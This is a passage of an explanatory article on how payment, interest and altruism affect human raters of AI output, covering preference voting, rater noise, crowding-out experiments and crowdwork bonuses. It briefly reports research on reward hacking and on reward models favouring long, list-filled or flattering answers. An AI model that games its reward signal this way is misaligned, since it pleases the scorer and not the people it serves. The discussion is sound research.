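# How payment, gamification and altruism change the quality of human evaluations of AI

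## What do human evaluators of AI do, and what counts as doing it well?

Human evaluators of AI judge what AI systems produce, and their judgments are recorded. Developers use these records to train new models. Developers and outside testers also use them to decide whether a model is good enough or safe enough to release. An evaluator may be a doctor grading medical advice, an employee of a data company choosing between two chatbot replies, or a hobbyist trying to talk a model into something it should refuse. Many evaluators work for money. Some take part because the task is presented as a game, and some because they care what the results are for. Whether these motives make people judge more or less carefully depends on what the work involves and what a careful judgment would look like.

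### The jobs

In a preference comparison, a rater (an evaluator who works through many short items) reads a prompt with two AI answers and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a common five-point scale, from strongly preferring A, through a tie, to strongly preferring B. Training often uses only which answer won, not the strength of the preference. The winner may be incorrect, because the rater still has to pick the less bad answer when both are wrong.

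Scoring against a checklist, or rubric, is slower. In OpenAI's test of medical advice, each item on the checklist has a criterion and a positive or negative number of points, and a doctor marks it as met or not met (*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Models now do some of this scoring. For *HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy and security advice, researchers wrote the checklists and scored one answer per question by hand, then tuned a model to apply the same checklists. The model's scores correlated with the researchers' scores at 0.96 on factual items but only 0.78 on how well the answer was expressed.

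Fact-checkers decide whether a claim is true, so the right answer doesn't depend on their taste. Judges of AI debates hear two models argue opposite sides and decide which is right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) combined the two jobs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They hired people on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to judge claims about COVID-19 while two copies of GPT-4o argued. Each judgment took about 11 minutes, and accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When a single model argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

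In red-teaming, testers probe a model for failures that nobody has recorded yet. They have no pair of responses to compare and no checklist to complete.

An industry of data vendors supports much of this work. Lambert describes a smallish contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches for six weeks and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the late ones. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular chatbots. Academic studies rely more on crowd workers, who pick up short paid tasks on a marketplace like Prolific, so the studies' results may not apply to the industry.

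### How votes become a score

Developers use people's comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer, and then use the reward model to train another model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with very little human time. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. One program fitted a reward model to their choices while another learned to behave in ways that the reward model scored highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes much the same process for chatbots. The chatbot learns to produce answers that score well, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

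The step from votes to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score and makes the vote depend on the difference:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict that each side will get 50% of the votes. A lead of 1 predicts 73%, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. The gap can also be calculated from a share of votes p, as ln(p / (1 − p)).

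The rule is a simplification, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways in which people break it. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Different raters may also want different things, and pairwise votes alone cannot separate their preferences.

### Random carelessness and shared shortcuts

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer A to B. A reward model trained on their votes would score A above B by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If 30% of the raters instead click at random without reading, A's share of the votes falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%. The reward model still scores A higher, but the gap shrinks by about a third, to 0.90.

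More votes make the order more reliable. A single vote from this pool favours A 71% of the time, while the majority of three votes favours A about 80% of the time, which matches one careful rater. With enough votes, the order is almost certain. But A's share of the votes still settles at 71%, not 80%. Recovering the true gap requires estimating how many raters are guessing and removing their effect: (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.80.

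Christiano and colleagues similarly assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people keep making some mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. This matters most when one answer is much better than the other. If 30% of raters guess, no answer can win more than 85% of the votes, however good it is, so the measured gap can't exceed 1.73.

Careless raters can also read but notice less, which is a milder problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates this by shrinking every gap in quality by the same factor. If the gaps are halved, a pair that raters got right 90% of the time drops to 75%. Liu and colleagues describe models that account for this by giving each rater a reliability number, but they add that one number may be too crude because the same person can be much better at judging some topics than others.

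Training seems to tolerate quite a lot of random error in labels. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet learning followed the same trend as with clean labels, though a little less tightly. The paper's theory implies that with noisy labels, it takes more comparisons for the trend to appear. The simulation involved no people, so the result covers only noise generated by the Bradley-Terry rule.

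When inattentive evaluators share a shortcut, they can make the wrong answer win. If the inattentive 30% in the 80% example all pick the longer answer, and B is longer, A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. If 40% take the shortcut, A's share falls to 48% and B wins. Another thousand votes from the same pool would only make the wrong result look more certain. Shared errors also weaken panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the judges' errors so correlated that the best single judge beat the whole panel.

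Human raters tend to share certain preferences. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people chose were consistently slightly longer than the ones they rejected. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators preferred assertive answers and that their overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular training set. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time.

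A list is sometimes the better answer, so that last figure does not prove a shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery, vagueness) and showed the pairs to people and to reward models. On average, people liked the exaggerated versions slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12, while the reward models scored them higher, with a correlation of +0.36. A mild preference in the votes can apparently become a strong one in a model trained on them.

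The bias toward long answers is also hard to remove afterwards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some of the best current reward models overcorrect and mark long answers down. It would be better to have raters who read both answers in the first place, which is why their motives are worth studying.

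### Five meanings of quality

The term "high-quality" may refer to any of five things when applied to human judgments, and a rater can do well on one while failing another.

The simplest measure of how well evaluators do is accuracy against a known answer, which works for fact-checking and for debates on settled questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) could measure accuracy because they had written the true and false statements themselves. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%. The starting accuracy was low partly by design, because about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. In ordinary rating work, most answers are unknown, so managers mix in a few golden questions, which have known answers, and hope that these resemble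 the rest.

Agreement between raters is a popular measure because it needs no answer key, but it can make raters look more reliable than they are. Two raters who each mark 90% of answers as acceptable without reading them will agree 82% of the time by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends measures that correct for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. For the two raters in this example, kappa is zero.

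Even corrected agreement doesn't show whether the raters are right. Raters who all favour the longer answer, for example, would score highly on it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They point out that raters may agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. Several interviewees knew this but still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expect it.

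Low agreement can be just as misleading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by doctors who scored AI answers against a checklist. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases, mostly over borderline answers. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the question left out context or was ambiguously worded. Differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. That figure captures doctors who are stricter or more lenient than their colleagues, but occasional inattention would fall within the unexplained variation, so it only partly rules out carelessness. Giving raters the same item twice would help distinguish careless raters, who contradict their own earlier answers, from those with unusual but settled views. Few studies do this; Harvey and colleagues cite a count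 of 56 papers out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

Most managers would like to pay for effort, and they can see traces of it, such as time spent. But more effort improves judgments only on some tasks, which are called effort-responsive. Finding a contradiction in a long answer is probably effort-responsive, but recalling a fact one never learned is not. Evaluators' tools also affect how accurate their judgments are. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators compared 100 pairs of answers using checklists. They were right 92% of the time with checklists written by people and 61% of the time with checklists written by a model. Two annotators is a tiny sample, but the drop is large, and laziness is an unlikely explanation because the same two people used both kinds of checklist.

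Candour means reporting what one believes. A rater can read both answers closely, prefer A, and still record B to match the other raters or please the client. This is called strategic labeling, and no one can detect it from a single click. It does the most harm in preference comparisons, where the developer wants to know the rater's honest opinion. A rater who passes off a chatbot's opinion as their own also lacks candour, even if the chatbot's judgment is good.

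Coverage of hard cases is easy to overlook because an average can be high even when evaluators miss them. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, scientists wrote checklists in advance and later reviewed the agents' papers. The checklists covered about 97% of the major weaknesses the scientists found, or 94% with all the papers pooled. The misses clustered in the papers that drew the most criticism. Coverage is nearly all that matters in red-teaming, since repeated reports of a known failure add nothing.

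### What a reward can change

People may evaluate AI for money, for fun or out of concern for others, and these motives can overlap. A paid rater, for example, may also enjoy the puzzle or want AI to be safe. Psychologists use the term "intrinsic motivation" for the wish to do a task for its own sake, out of interest, pride or concern for its purpose. Much of the debate about rewards is over whether an outside reward adds to this motivation or reduces it.

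No reward can fix every cause of bad judgments. Harvey and colleagues trace faulty labels to five sources: raters who do not follow the instructions, unclear instructions, items with too little information, questions that depend on personal values, and raters who are the wrong people to ask. A bonus might get a rater to reread the instructions, but it will not make vague instructions clear.

A reward that has an effect may change how people work or who takes part. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 raters read and 30 click at random, so A gets 71% of the votes. If a higher fee persuades 15 of the clickers to start reading, their behaviour changes and A's share rises to 75.5%. If the fee instead changes nobody's habits but attracts 30 newcomers who also click at random, A's share drops to 66%, although the original raters work exactly as before. Anyone who looked only at the totals might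 mistake this selection effect for a sign that the money had made people careless.

Screening also produces selection effects. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 candidates and kept 68 based on their beliefs about COVID-19, so the study's accuracy figures describe those 68 people, not Prolific's users in general. An experimenter who recruits everyone on the same terms and then randomly assigns the higher fee can measure its effect on behaviour separately from selection, as long as few people drop out. Advertising different fees to different people combines the two effects, and separating them requires a further step, such as moving everyone to the same fee after they sign up.

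## When does a reward weaken the wish to do a task well?

Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying blood donors would reduce both the supply and the quality of a country's blood. He compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many sold their blood. He reasoned that payment takes away the chance to make a gift, so people who gave out of goodwill stop donating, and that it also attracts people who need the money badly enough to hide an illness. The first effect is a change in existing donors' behavior and the second is a selection effect, but comparing two countries could not separate them.

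Economists call it "crowding out" when an outside reward or control weakens intrinsic motivation. If this happens to people who evaluate AI, a company could pay for more judgments and get less careful ones. None of the experiments below involved judging AI, though one asked people to rate things.

### Puzzles, pens and nuclear waste

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci published three small experiments as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. He expected that people who already enjoyed a task would do it less after a reward ended than they had before it began. Most psychologists then expected a reward to increase a behaviour while the reward lasted, and the behaviour to gradually return to its old level afterwards.

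Twenty-four students each attended three sessions on different days, where they assembled Soma puzzles, blocks that fit together into set shapes. In the middle of each session, Deci told the student to do anything they liked, then left them for eight minutes in the room, which also had magazines. He watched through a one-way window and timed how long the student kept working on the puzzles. In the second session he offered twelve of the students $1 for each puzzle they solved, and in the third he told them that the money had run out.

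While the money was on offer, the paid students spent about five minutes of the break on the puzzles, up from three and a half or four, according to *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a summary by the consultancy Zviran. When the payment stopped, they spent less time on the puzzles than they had before it began. Lavorata (2013) reports in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* that this drop was 77.6 seconds relative to the change in the unpaid group, or about a sixth of the break. With twelve people in each group, it was only marginally significant.

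In another experiment, eight students wrote headlines for a college newspaper in two teams, and Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. Deci measured motivation by speed and didn't assess the headlines' quality. In the remaining experiment, he praised students for solving puzzles instead of paying them, and their interest held up while the control group's declined.

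*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), a sympathetic history, concedes that a leading journal would probably reject such small and shaky studies today. It credits the 1971 paper mainly with the method of timing what people do when they think nobody is watching or paying. It also describes follow-up experiments from 1972, in which Deci paid some students just for turning up. This flat payment did not reduce their later interest, but payment for each puzzle did.

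In a 1973 study, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested whether a reward weakens children's wish to draw. They chose nursery school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group agreed to draw in order to win a "Good Player" certificate, another drew and got the certificate as a surprise, and the third drew and got nothing. A week or two later, the teachers set out the pens during free play, and observers recorded how long each child used them. Children who had drawn to win the certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing with the pens, compared with 16.7% for those who got nothing and 18.1% for those who got the certificate as a surprise.

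The surprise group's results suggest that the damage comes from drawing in order to get a prize rather than from receiving it. Judges also rated the pictures that children drew for the certificate as poorer than the rest. This is one of the few early findings about the quality of work done while people still expected a reward. In another, from a 1971 study by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, teenagers who had been promised a tour of a university psychology department did worse on their tasks.

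The Swiss economist Bruno Frey coined the term "crowding out" in 1997, according to The Decision Lab's *Crowding Out*, and sought the evidence that Titmuss had lacked. Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had asked people in a Swiss district whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the interviewers asked again and added yearly compensation. The effect is large, but the survey measured people's stated willingness to accept a civic duty rather than how well they did a job.

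### Why a reward might backfire

Deci's own explanation was a loss of autonomy. People like to feel that they are the source of their own actions, and a reward can make them feel that someone else is controlling them. Deci later added that a reward controls people, which lowers their motivation, but can also show them that they are doing well, which raises it. Payment per puzzle mostly has the first effect, while praise mostly has the second. *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context*, an experiment with 96 students, supported this account by finding that a reward's effect depended on which aspect stood out more. If the account is right, telling raters "you must reach 95% to be paid" should do more harm than telling them "you got 95% right, and here is a bonus", even if the money is the same.

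Lepper and colleagues offered a different account, based on Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception. People often infer their own motives from the circumstances, as an outsider would. A child who has drawn for a certificate concludes that drawing is something one does for certificates, even if the child never felt controlled. The theory also explains why the surprise certificate did no harm, since a child can't have been drawing for a prize that nobody had mentioned.

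Economists tend to focus on what workers infer from the offer of a reward. In a 2003 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, an employer knows more about the job than the worker does, so the worker may take a bonus as a sign that the job is unpleasant or that the employer doesn't trust people to do it properly without one. Either inference makes the job less appealing. High pay can also make the job more appealing if it suggests that the work is important. These inferences should matter most to beginners, because a rater who has already compared thousands of chatbot answers knows how dull the work is and learns little about that from a bonus.

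In 2006 Bénabou and Tirole added a concern for reputation. People who do a good deed appear generous to others and to themselves. Payment weakens that impression, because they could equally have done it for the money. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier (2009) tested the idea by having students press keys to earn money for charity. Paying the students as well made them work harder in private but had little effect when others would learn of it. Most raters work anonymously, so they have little public reputation to lose, although they may still care how they see themselves. A volunteer who publishes a model's failures under their own name is putting more of their reputation at risk.

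Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe a related interpretation, in which people infer what an activity is for from how they are paid. Someone who is asked for help and given a flat fee sees the task as a favour, while someone paid per item sees it as a trade.

### When higher pay lowers effort

A short formula covers most of these accounts. Let e be the effort a worker puts in, w the pay for each unit of effort, and θ (theta) the value that the worker personally places on each unit, whether from interest, pride or goodwill. Effort also has a cost, which rises faster the harder one works:

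utility = w·e + θ·e − c·e²/2

The worker does best by stopping at the point where another unit of effort costs as much as it brings in, which gives

e = (w + θ) / c

If intrinsic motivation, θ, never changes, higher pay always increases effort. Crowding out means that θ depends on the pay per unit, w. Effort then falls only if raising w by a dollar reduces θ by more than a dollar's worth.

Suppose that c is 1, and that θ is 5 for an unpaid worker but drops to 2 with any pay. The unpaid worker's effort is 5. Pay of 1 lowers it to 3, pay of 3 returns it to 5, and pay of 6 raises it to 8. If the employer then stops paying and θ stays at 2, effort falls to 2. An employer who paid 6 from the start would see only an effort of 8 and might conclude that pay had crowded nothing out, although effort would have been 11 if θ had stayed at 5.

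The formula also sets a limit on the damage. Pay can't crowd out more intrinsic motivation than there is, so as long as θ does not turn negative, any pay rate above the original θ must raise effort. When people find a task dull and don't care about its purpose, θ is close to zero and even modest pay should help. (Resentment could push θ below zero, for example after a pay cut.)

Effort in this formula is a single number, but a rater divides it between getting through items and reading them properly. If pay depends only on the number of items and pride depends only on care, a higher piece rate (a fixed payment per item) draws time away from reading even when θ has not changed. The work gets sloppier although the rater cares as much as before, so the decline could easily be mistaken for crowding out.

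### Very small and very large payments

Gneezy and Rustichini found the dip at low pay in two experiments, which they describe in *Pay Enough* (a 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000). Unlike Deci, they measured performance while the reward was on offer. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a psychometric test, chosen to depend more on effort than on knowledge. Everyone received 60 shekels for turning up. Forty students got nothing more, and the others got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

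| Pay per correct answer | Average correct, out of 50 | Students with fewer than 16 correct, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

The students who got an extra tenth of a shekel did worse than those who got nothing extra, though the difference was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). A tenth of a shekel was worth about three US cents at the time, based on the exchange rate in Rydval and Ortmann's reanalysis, *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*.

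Much of the gap between the lowest-paid students and those given no extra pay came from people who had more or less given up. Eight of the forty students on the lowest rate answered nothing correctly, compared with four of those on no extra pay. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the lowest-paid averaged 30.7 and those with no extra pay averaged 33.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If six of the lowest-paid students had scored below 16, instead of eleven, that group's average would have been about 26.4, closing roughly three-fifths of the overall gap. Rydval and Ortmann interpret the zeros as a refusal to take part and agree that the tiny payment may have felt like an insult. They add that ability affected scores more than pay did. Scores in the two best-paid groups ranged from 16 to 50, while the largest difference between any two groups' median scores was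 13.

This is fairly good news for someone running a rating project, because a few golden questions would identify a rater who has given up. A slight loss of care among raters who are still trying would be much harder to detect, and the test shows little sign of one.

In the other experiment, a token payment seems to have reduced the effort even of people who were working hard. Ninety pairs of Israeli high-school students collected for charity door to door. Pairs who got only a talk about the importance of the cause brought in 239 shekels on average. Those who were paid a sum worth 1% of their collection brought in 154, and those on 10% brought in 219. Again some pairs gave up. Nine of the thirty pairs on 1% collected nothing, against three of the thirty unpaid pairs. But the ten best pairs on 1% also collected much less than the ten best unpaid pairs, 316 shekels against 439, and that difference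 was clearly significant.

Gneezy and Rustichini also asked other students to act as employers whose own earnings depended on the results. In the test experiment, 46 out of 53 chose to pay the tenth of a shekel out of their own pockets, although it led to worse results than offering no payment. People who buy ratings may well have the same instinct. But once any money was on offer, a larger amount never noticeably worsened the results.

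The dip may occur even when people have no interest in the task. James Heyman and Dan Ariely (2004) found a similar pattern with a task designed to be no fun, as Huffman and Bognanno (2018) note in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*. Presumably the unpaid participants saw the task as a favour to the researchers, while those offered a small payment saw it as badly paid work. In the formula, θ would include the wish to be helpful as well as enjoyment. Paid raters have usually agreed to work for money before they see the first item, so for them this drop may already have happened.

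Very large rewards can also hurt performance, presumably because people who want to do well choke under the pressure. Ariely, Uri Gneezy, George Loewenstein and Nina Mazar (2009) had villagers in India play games that tested memory, creativity and motor skill. The top prizes added up to about half a year's typical spending, and the people who could win them did worst. In a follow-up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students could earn up to $30 or up to $300. The bigger sum made them better at pressing two keys quickly but worse at adding numbers. Rating pays by the cent or the hour, so few raters will face stakes like these, but a rule that bans people for a handful of mistakes might create similar pressure.

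### Blood, condoms and a street festival

Later researchers tested Titmuss's claim directly and got mixed results. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) invited 262 people in Gothenburg, Sweden, to take the health examination required of new blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give that money to charity. Men showed no clear effect. The six groups, divided by sex and payment option, averaged about 44 people each, so the difference between the sexes may not be real. Women's higher agreement when they could donate the money fits the idea that payment harms people's image of themselves.

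Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) had far more data, from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment. Offering gifts brought in more donors, and more valuable gifts brought in even more. The share of donors turned away as ineligible did not rise, which counts against Titmuss's fear of worse blood. But many of the extra donors had skipped a nearby drive that offered no gift. These results do not directly contradict the Swedish study, because the Swedes were deciding whether to become donors and were offered cash, whereas the Americans were offered gifts and many had given before. Claudia Niza and colleagues (2013) pooled the available trials and found no clear effect in either direction.

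In Zambia, a public health organisation recruited hairdressers to sell condoms to their customers. In *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack compared a volunteer contract with small financial rewards, large financial rewards and non-financial rewards. Hairdressers offered non-financial rewards put in the most effort, and the researchers saw no sign that money crowded out the hairdressers' motivation.

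Huffman and Bognanno studied a setting closer to ordinary paid work. A marketing agency had hired 39 people at $18 an hour to sign up customers at a street festival. For one hour, 20 of them, chosen at random, also earned a bonus of $5 per sign-up, and they knew from the start that the bonus would end. They got 80% more sign-ups than the others during that hour, but 75% and 67% fewer in the last two hours of the day.

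They had also been about 25% behind before the bonus began, so the bonus did not cause all of the later gap. By the final hour, both groups were getting so few sign-ups that percentages exaggerate the difference. In a survey afterwards, the bonus group reported no more fatigue than the rest, which counts against tiredness as an explanation. Some said the bonus had reduced their motivation, and a minority said it had increased it. The experiment suggests that a temporary bonus can leave paid workers less willing to work. It doesn't show whether they would also become less careful, because a sign-up was just a text message, which workers could hardly do well or badly.

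### The dispute between the meta-analyses

By the 1990s, researchers had run about a hundred laboratory experiments on rewards and interest, most of them small. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled them in 1994 and concluded that rewards did minimal harm to interest. Two years later, Cameron and Robert Eisenberger described the harm as a "myth". Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) replied with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments and reached the opposite conclusion.

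Both sides measured the effect by d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the usual spread between people. Across all kinds of reward, Deci and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.24 on later free-choice behaviour. For tangible rewards that people expected, it was −0.36, which would put the average rewarded person at about the 36th percentile of the unrewarded group. Praise had a positive effect. People's reported interest changed less than their behaviour.

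Cameron and Pierce's 1994 analysis averaged boring tasks in with interesting ones. Deci and colleagues objected that a reward can't destroy an interest that isn't there. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan call the analysis seriously flawed. According to Lavorata, it left out about 20% of the effects. Ryan and colleagues add that some numbers were wrong and some experiments were in the wrong category. Richard Ryan is also an author of the rival meta-analysis.

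A 2001 meta-analysis by Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko challenged the 1999 results, although Ryan and colleagues write that nobody has seriously done so. It separated interesting tasks from dull ones and found that rewards increased later interest in the dull ones. On interesting tasks, tangible rewards reduced interest when people expected them and the rewards had little to do with how well they performed. When the reward depended on reaching a certain standard, interest stayed the same or went up.

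Both camps find that promising people money or prizes merely for doing something they enjoy makes them less likely to do it later without a reward, and that praise is harmless or helpful. They disagree about rewards for good performance, which Deci and colleagues also found harmful (d = −0.28). This disagreement matters for rating because a bonus for accuracy rewards good performance, while a flat rate per item is closer to the kind of reward that both camps consider harmful on enjoyable tasks.

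The reliability of a meta-analysis depends on the quality of its experiments. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed more than 100 of these experiments in *Do monetary incentives undermine performance on intrinsically enjoyable tasks?* and found that the typical sample was 15 people. The experiments measured time spent on a task, output or speed, but none reported all three. Someone who solves the same number of puzzles in less time looks less motivated if judged by time spent, but more productive if judged by speed. With such small samples and a choice of measures, chance results can easily be published.

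### Quantity, quality and cookies

Most of these experiments timed how long people kept at a task after the reward had stopped. AI developers care more about how good the work is while the pay continues. Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) addressed this in a meta-analysis of 183 samples from school, work and sport, covering more than 200,000 people. People with more intrinsic motivation tended to perform better with or without incentives, although the link was weaker when the incentive depended directly on performance. When both were analysed together, intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity.

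It is unclear whether payment mainly increases how much work people do while interest mainly improves how well they do it. Much of the evidence on intrinsic motivation is correlational, and people who are good at something tend to enjoy it, so raising someone's interest might improve their work less than the figures suggest. Other reviews also disagree about whether payment improves quality. G. Douglas Jenkins and colleagues (1998) found that financial incentives were related to the quantity of work but not to its quality. Yanina Garbers and Udo Konradt (2014), with a larger set of workplace studies, found a slightly bigger effect on quality (0.39) than on quantity (0.28). The effect on quality probably depends on whether the employer pays for quality. Ji Hyun Kim, Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang (2022) found that money still improved performance on interesting tasks, on average.

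Esteves-Sorenson and Broce ran the experiment that most resembles rating. They recruited volunteers to taste and evaluate cookies for what seemed to be ordinary market research, with more cookies as the only reward. At the first session they surprised some volunteers with an offer of 75 cents per cookie evaluated, and at the second they told them the payments had ended. Another group was never paid.

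In *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian that volunteers paid 75 cents rated 62% more cookies than the unpaid group during the paid session and worked 29% faster. After the payments stopped, they still rated slightly more cookies than the unpaid group. If payment had crowded out their motivation, they should have rated fewer. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce think standard economics explains their results better.

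After the payments ended, however, the group that had lost its pay appeared to rate more sloppily than people who had never been paid. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and a count of completed ratings would not have shown it. Esteves-Sorenson suspects lost morale or retaliation over the broken expectation, rather than a loss of interest in cookies. Another group knew from the beginning that only the first session would be paid, and its performance did not suffer.

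### How much do raters have to lose?

Unlike Deci's students, people who compare chatbot answers for a living are paid from the first item to the last, so the question of what they would do for nothing rarely comes up. Gneezy and Rustichini's results for people already on a piece rate are more relevant, and they show that better pay brought better work until the improvement levelled off. Raters may also never have found the task interesting. In that case, both camps in the dispute over the meta-analyses expect rewards to do little harm. The formula predicts the same, because when θ is near zero there is little motivation to crowd out.

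The assumption of low interest won't hold for everyone, however. Some raters like working out which answer is right or want AI systems to be safe. The doctors who score medical advice and the scientists who write checklists for research agents presumably care about getting their own subject right. A poorly chosen reward could badly weaken these people's motivation, especially when the job depends on care that nobody can measure. A volunteer who looks for dangerous behaviour in a model and is then offered a few cents per report is in much the same position as the students who collected for charity on a 1% commission.

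When their pay changes, ordinary raters work under conditions closer to those of the classic experiments. A data company that runs a bonus for a week and then ends it repeats the design of Huffman and Bognanno's festival study. A company that cuts its rate without warning repeats the cookie experiment, and should check the quality of the ratings as well as the number. The cookie experiment suggests that a company should say in advance when a bonus will end, if it can, although the festival workers also had notice and their output still fell.

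The way the company pays raters may matter as much as the amount. Deci's students lost interest when he paid them per puzzle but not when he paid them for turning up, which suggests an hourly wage is better for raters who enjoy the work. An hourly wage also removes the reason to rush, but it doesn't give bored raters a reason to read carefully. A bonus for accuracy would, and they have little interest in the work for it to weaken.

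## Does paying raters more, or paying for accuracy, improve their judgments?

A company that wants better ratings can pay more for every rating or pay extra for accurate ones. Researchers have tried both on crowd workers, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. The workers proofread articles, compared photographs and judged whether a wheelchair user could get into a building. None of them compared chatbot answers, so the results apply to AI evaluation only as far as the tasks are similar.

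### More money for each item

In a much-cited 2009 study, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered people different rates of pay to put traffic photographs in order and to find words in grids of letters. People on higher rates did more work, but the quality of their work was no better.

Mason and Watts used anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers against the first one seen, to explain why higher pay did not make workers more careful. When they asked workers afterwards what a fair payment would have been, the answers were consistently higher than the actual payment and rose with it (reported in Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013, *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*). On this explanation, better-paid workers still felt underpaid, so they had no more reason to take care than those paid less.

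Yin and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation: when people are paid a flat fee per item and can do as many items as they like, they earn more by rushing, however high the fee is.

Mason and Watts also compared piece rates with a quota, which pays only for a completed set. Workers paid by quota did better work for less money. A quota suits a word puzzle because missing words are easy to spot. But a rater can complete a batch of a hundred preference comparisons by clicking a hundred times without reading the responses, so a company that pays by quota would still have to check the judgments.

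The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction* recounts that Watts later used the results to question whether higher salaries improve performance. The experiment's tasks paid only a few cents, so it is weak evidence about salaries. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an experiment closer to real work, in which paid workers labelled information about disasters. Higher pay did not always bring more or better work, and it sometimes made the labels less accurate. The researchers struggled to find enough participants, so the drop in accuracy may not be reliable.

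### A dollar for finding the typos

Performance-based pay depends on measured accuracy or quality. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested it most thoroughly in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. All workers got a base fee of 50 cents. Some got nothing more, some got an extra dollar regardless of performance, and some could earn the extra dollar by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found.

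Workers offered the conditional dollar found about 1.3 more typos than workers paid only the basic fee. The evidence is not overwhelming (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test for improvement), but the gain was nearly the same in a second experiment with new workers. Workers given the unconditional dollar also found about 1.3 more typos, but this cost $1.50 per worker in total, compared with an average of $0.97 when workers had to earn the bonus.

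To explain why a higher flat payment worked here and not for Mason and Watts, Ho and colleagues point to the fear of rejection. Buyers on Mechanical Turk can refuse bad work, leaving the worker with no payment and a worse standing on the site, so workers may treat even a flat fee as conditional on quality. To test this, the researchers promised half the workers their basic fee if they found a single typo, and put one before the third line. Among workers offered no bonus, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. Among workers offered the unconditional dollar, those with the promise found 1.3 fewer. The promise made no clear difference among workers offered the conditional dollar, presumably because they already had a target to meet.

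Ho and colleagues put these beliefs into a formula. A worker picks the level of quality that makes this sum as large as possible:

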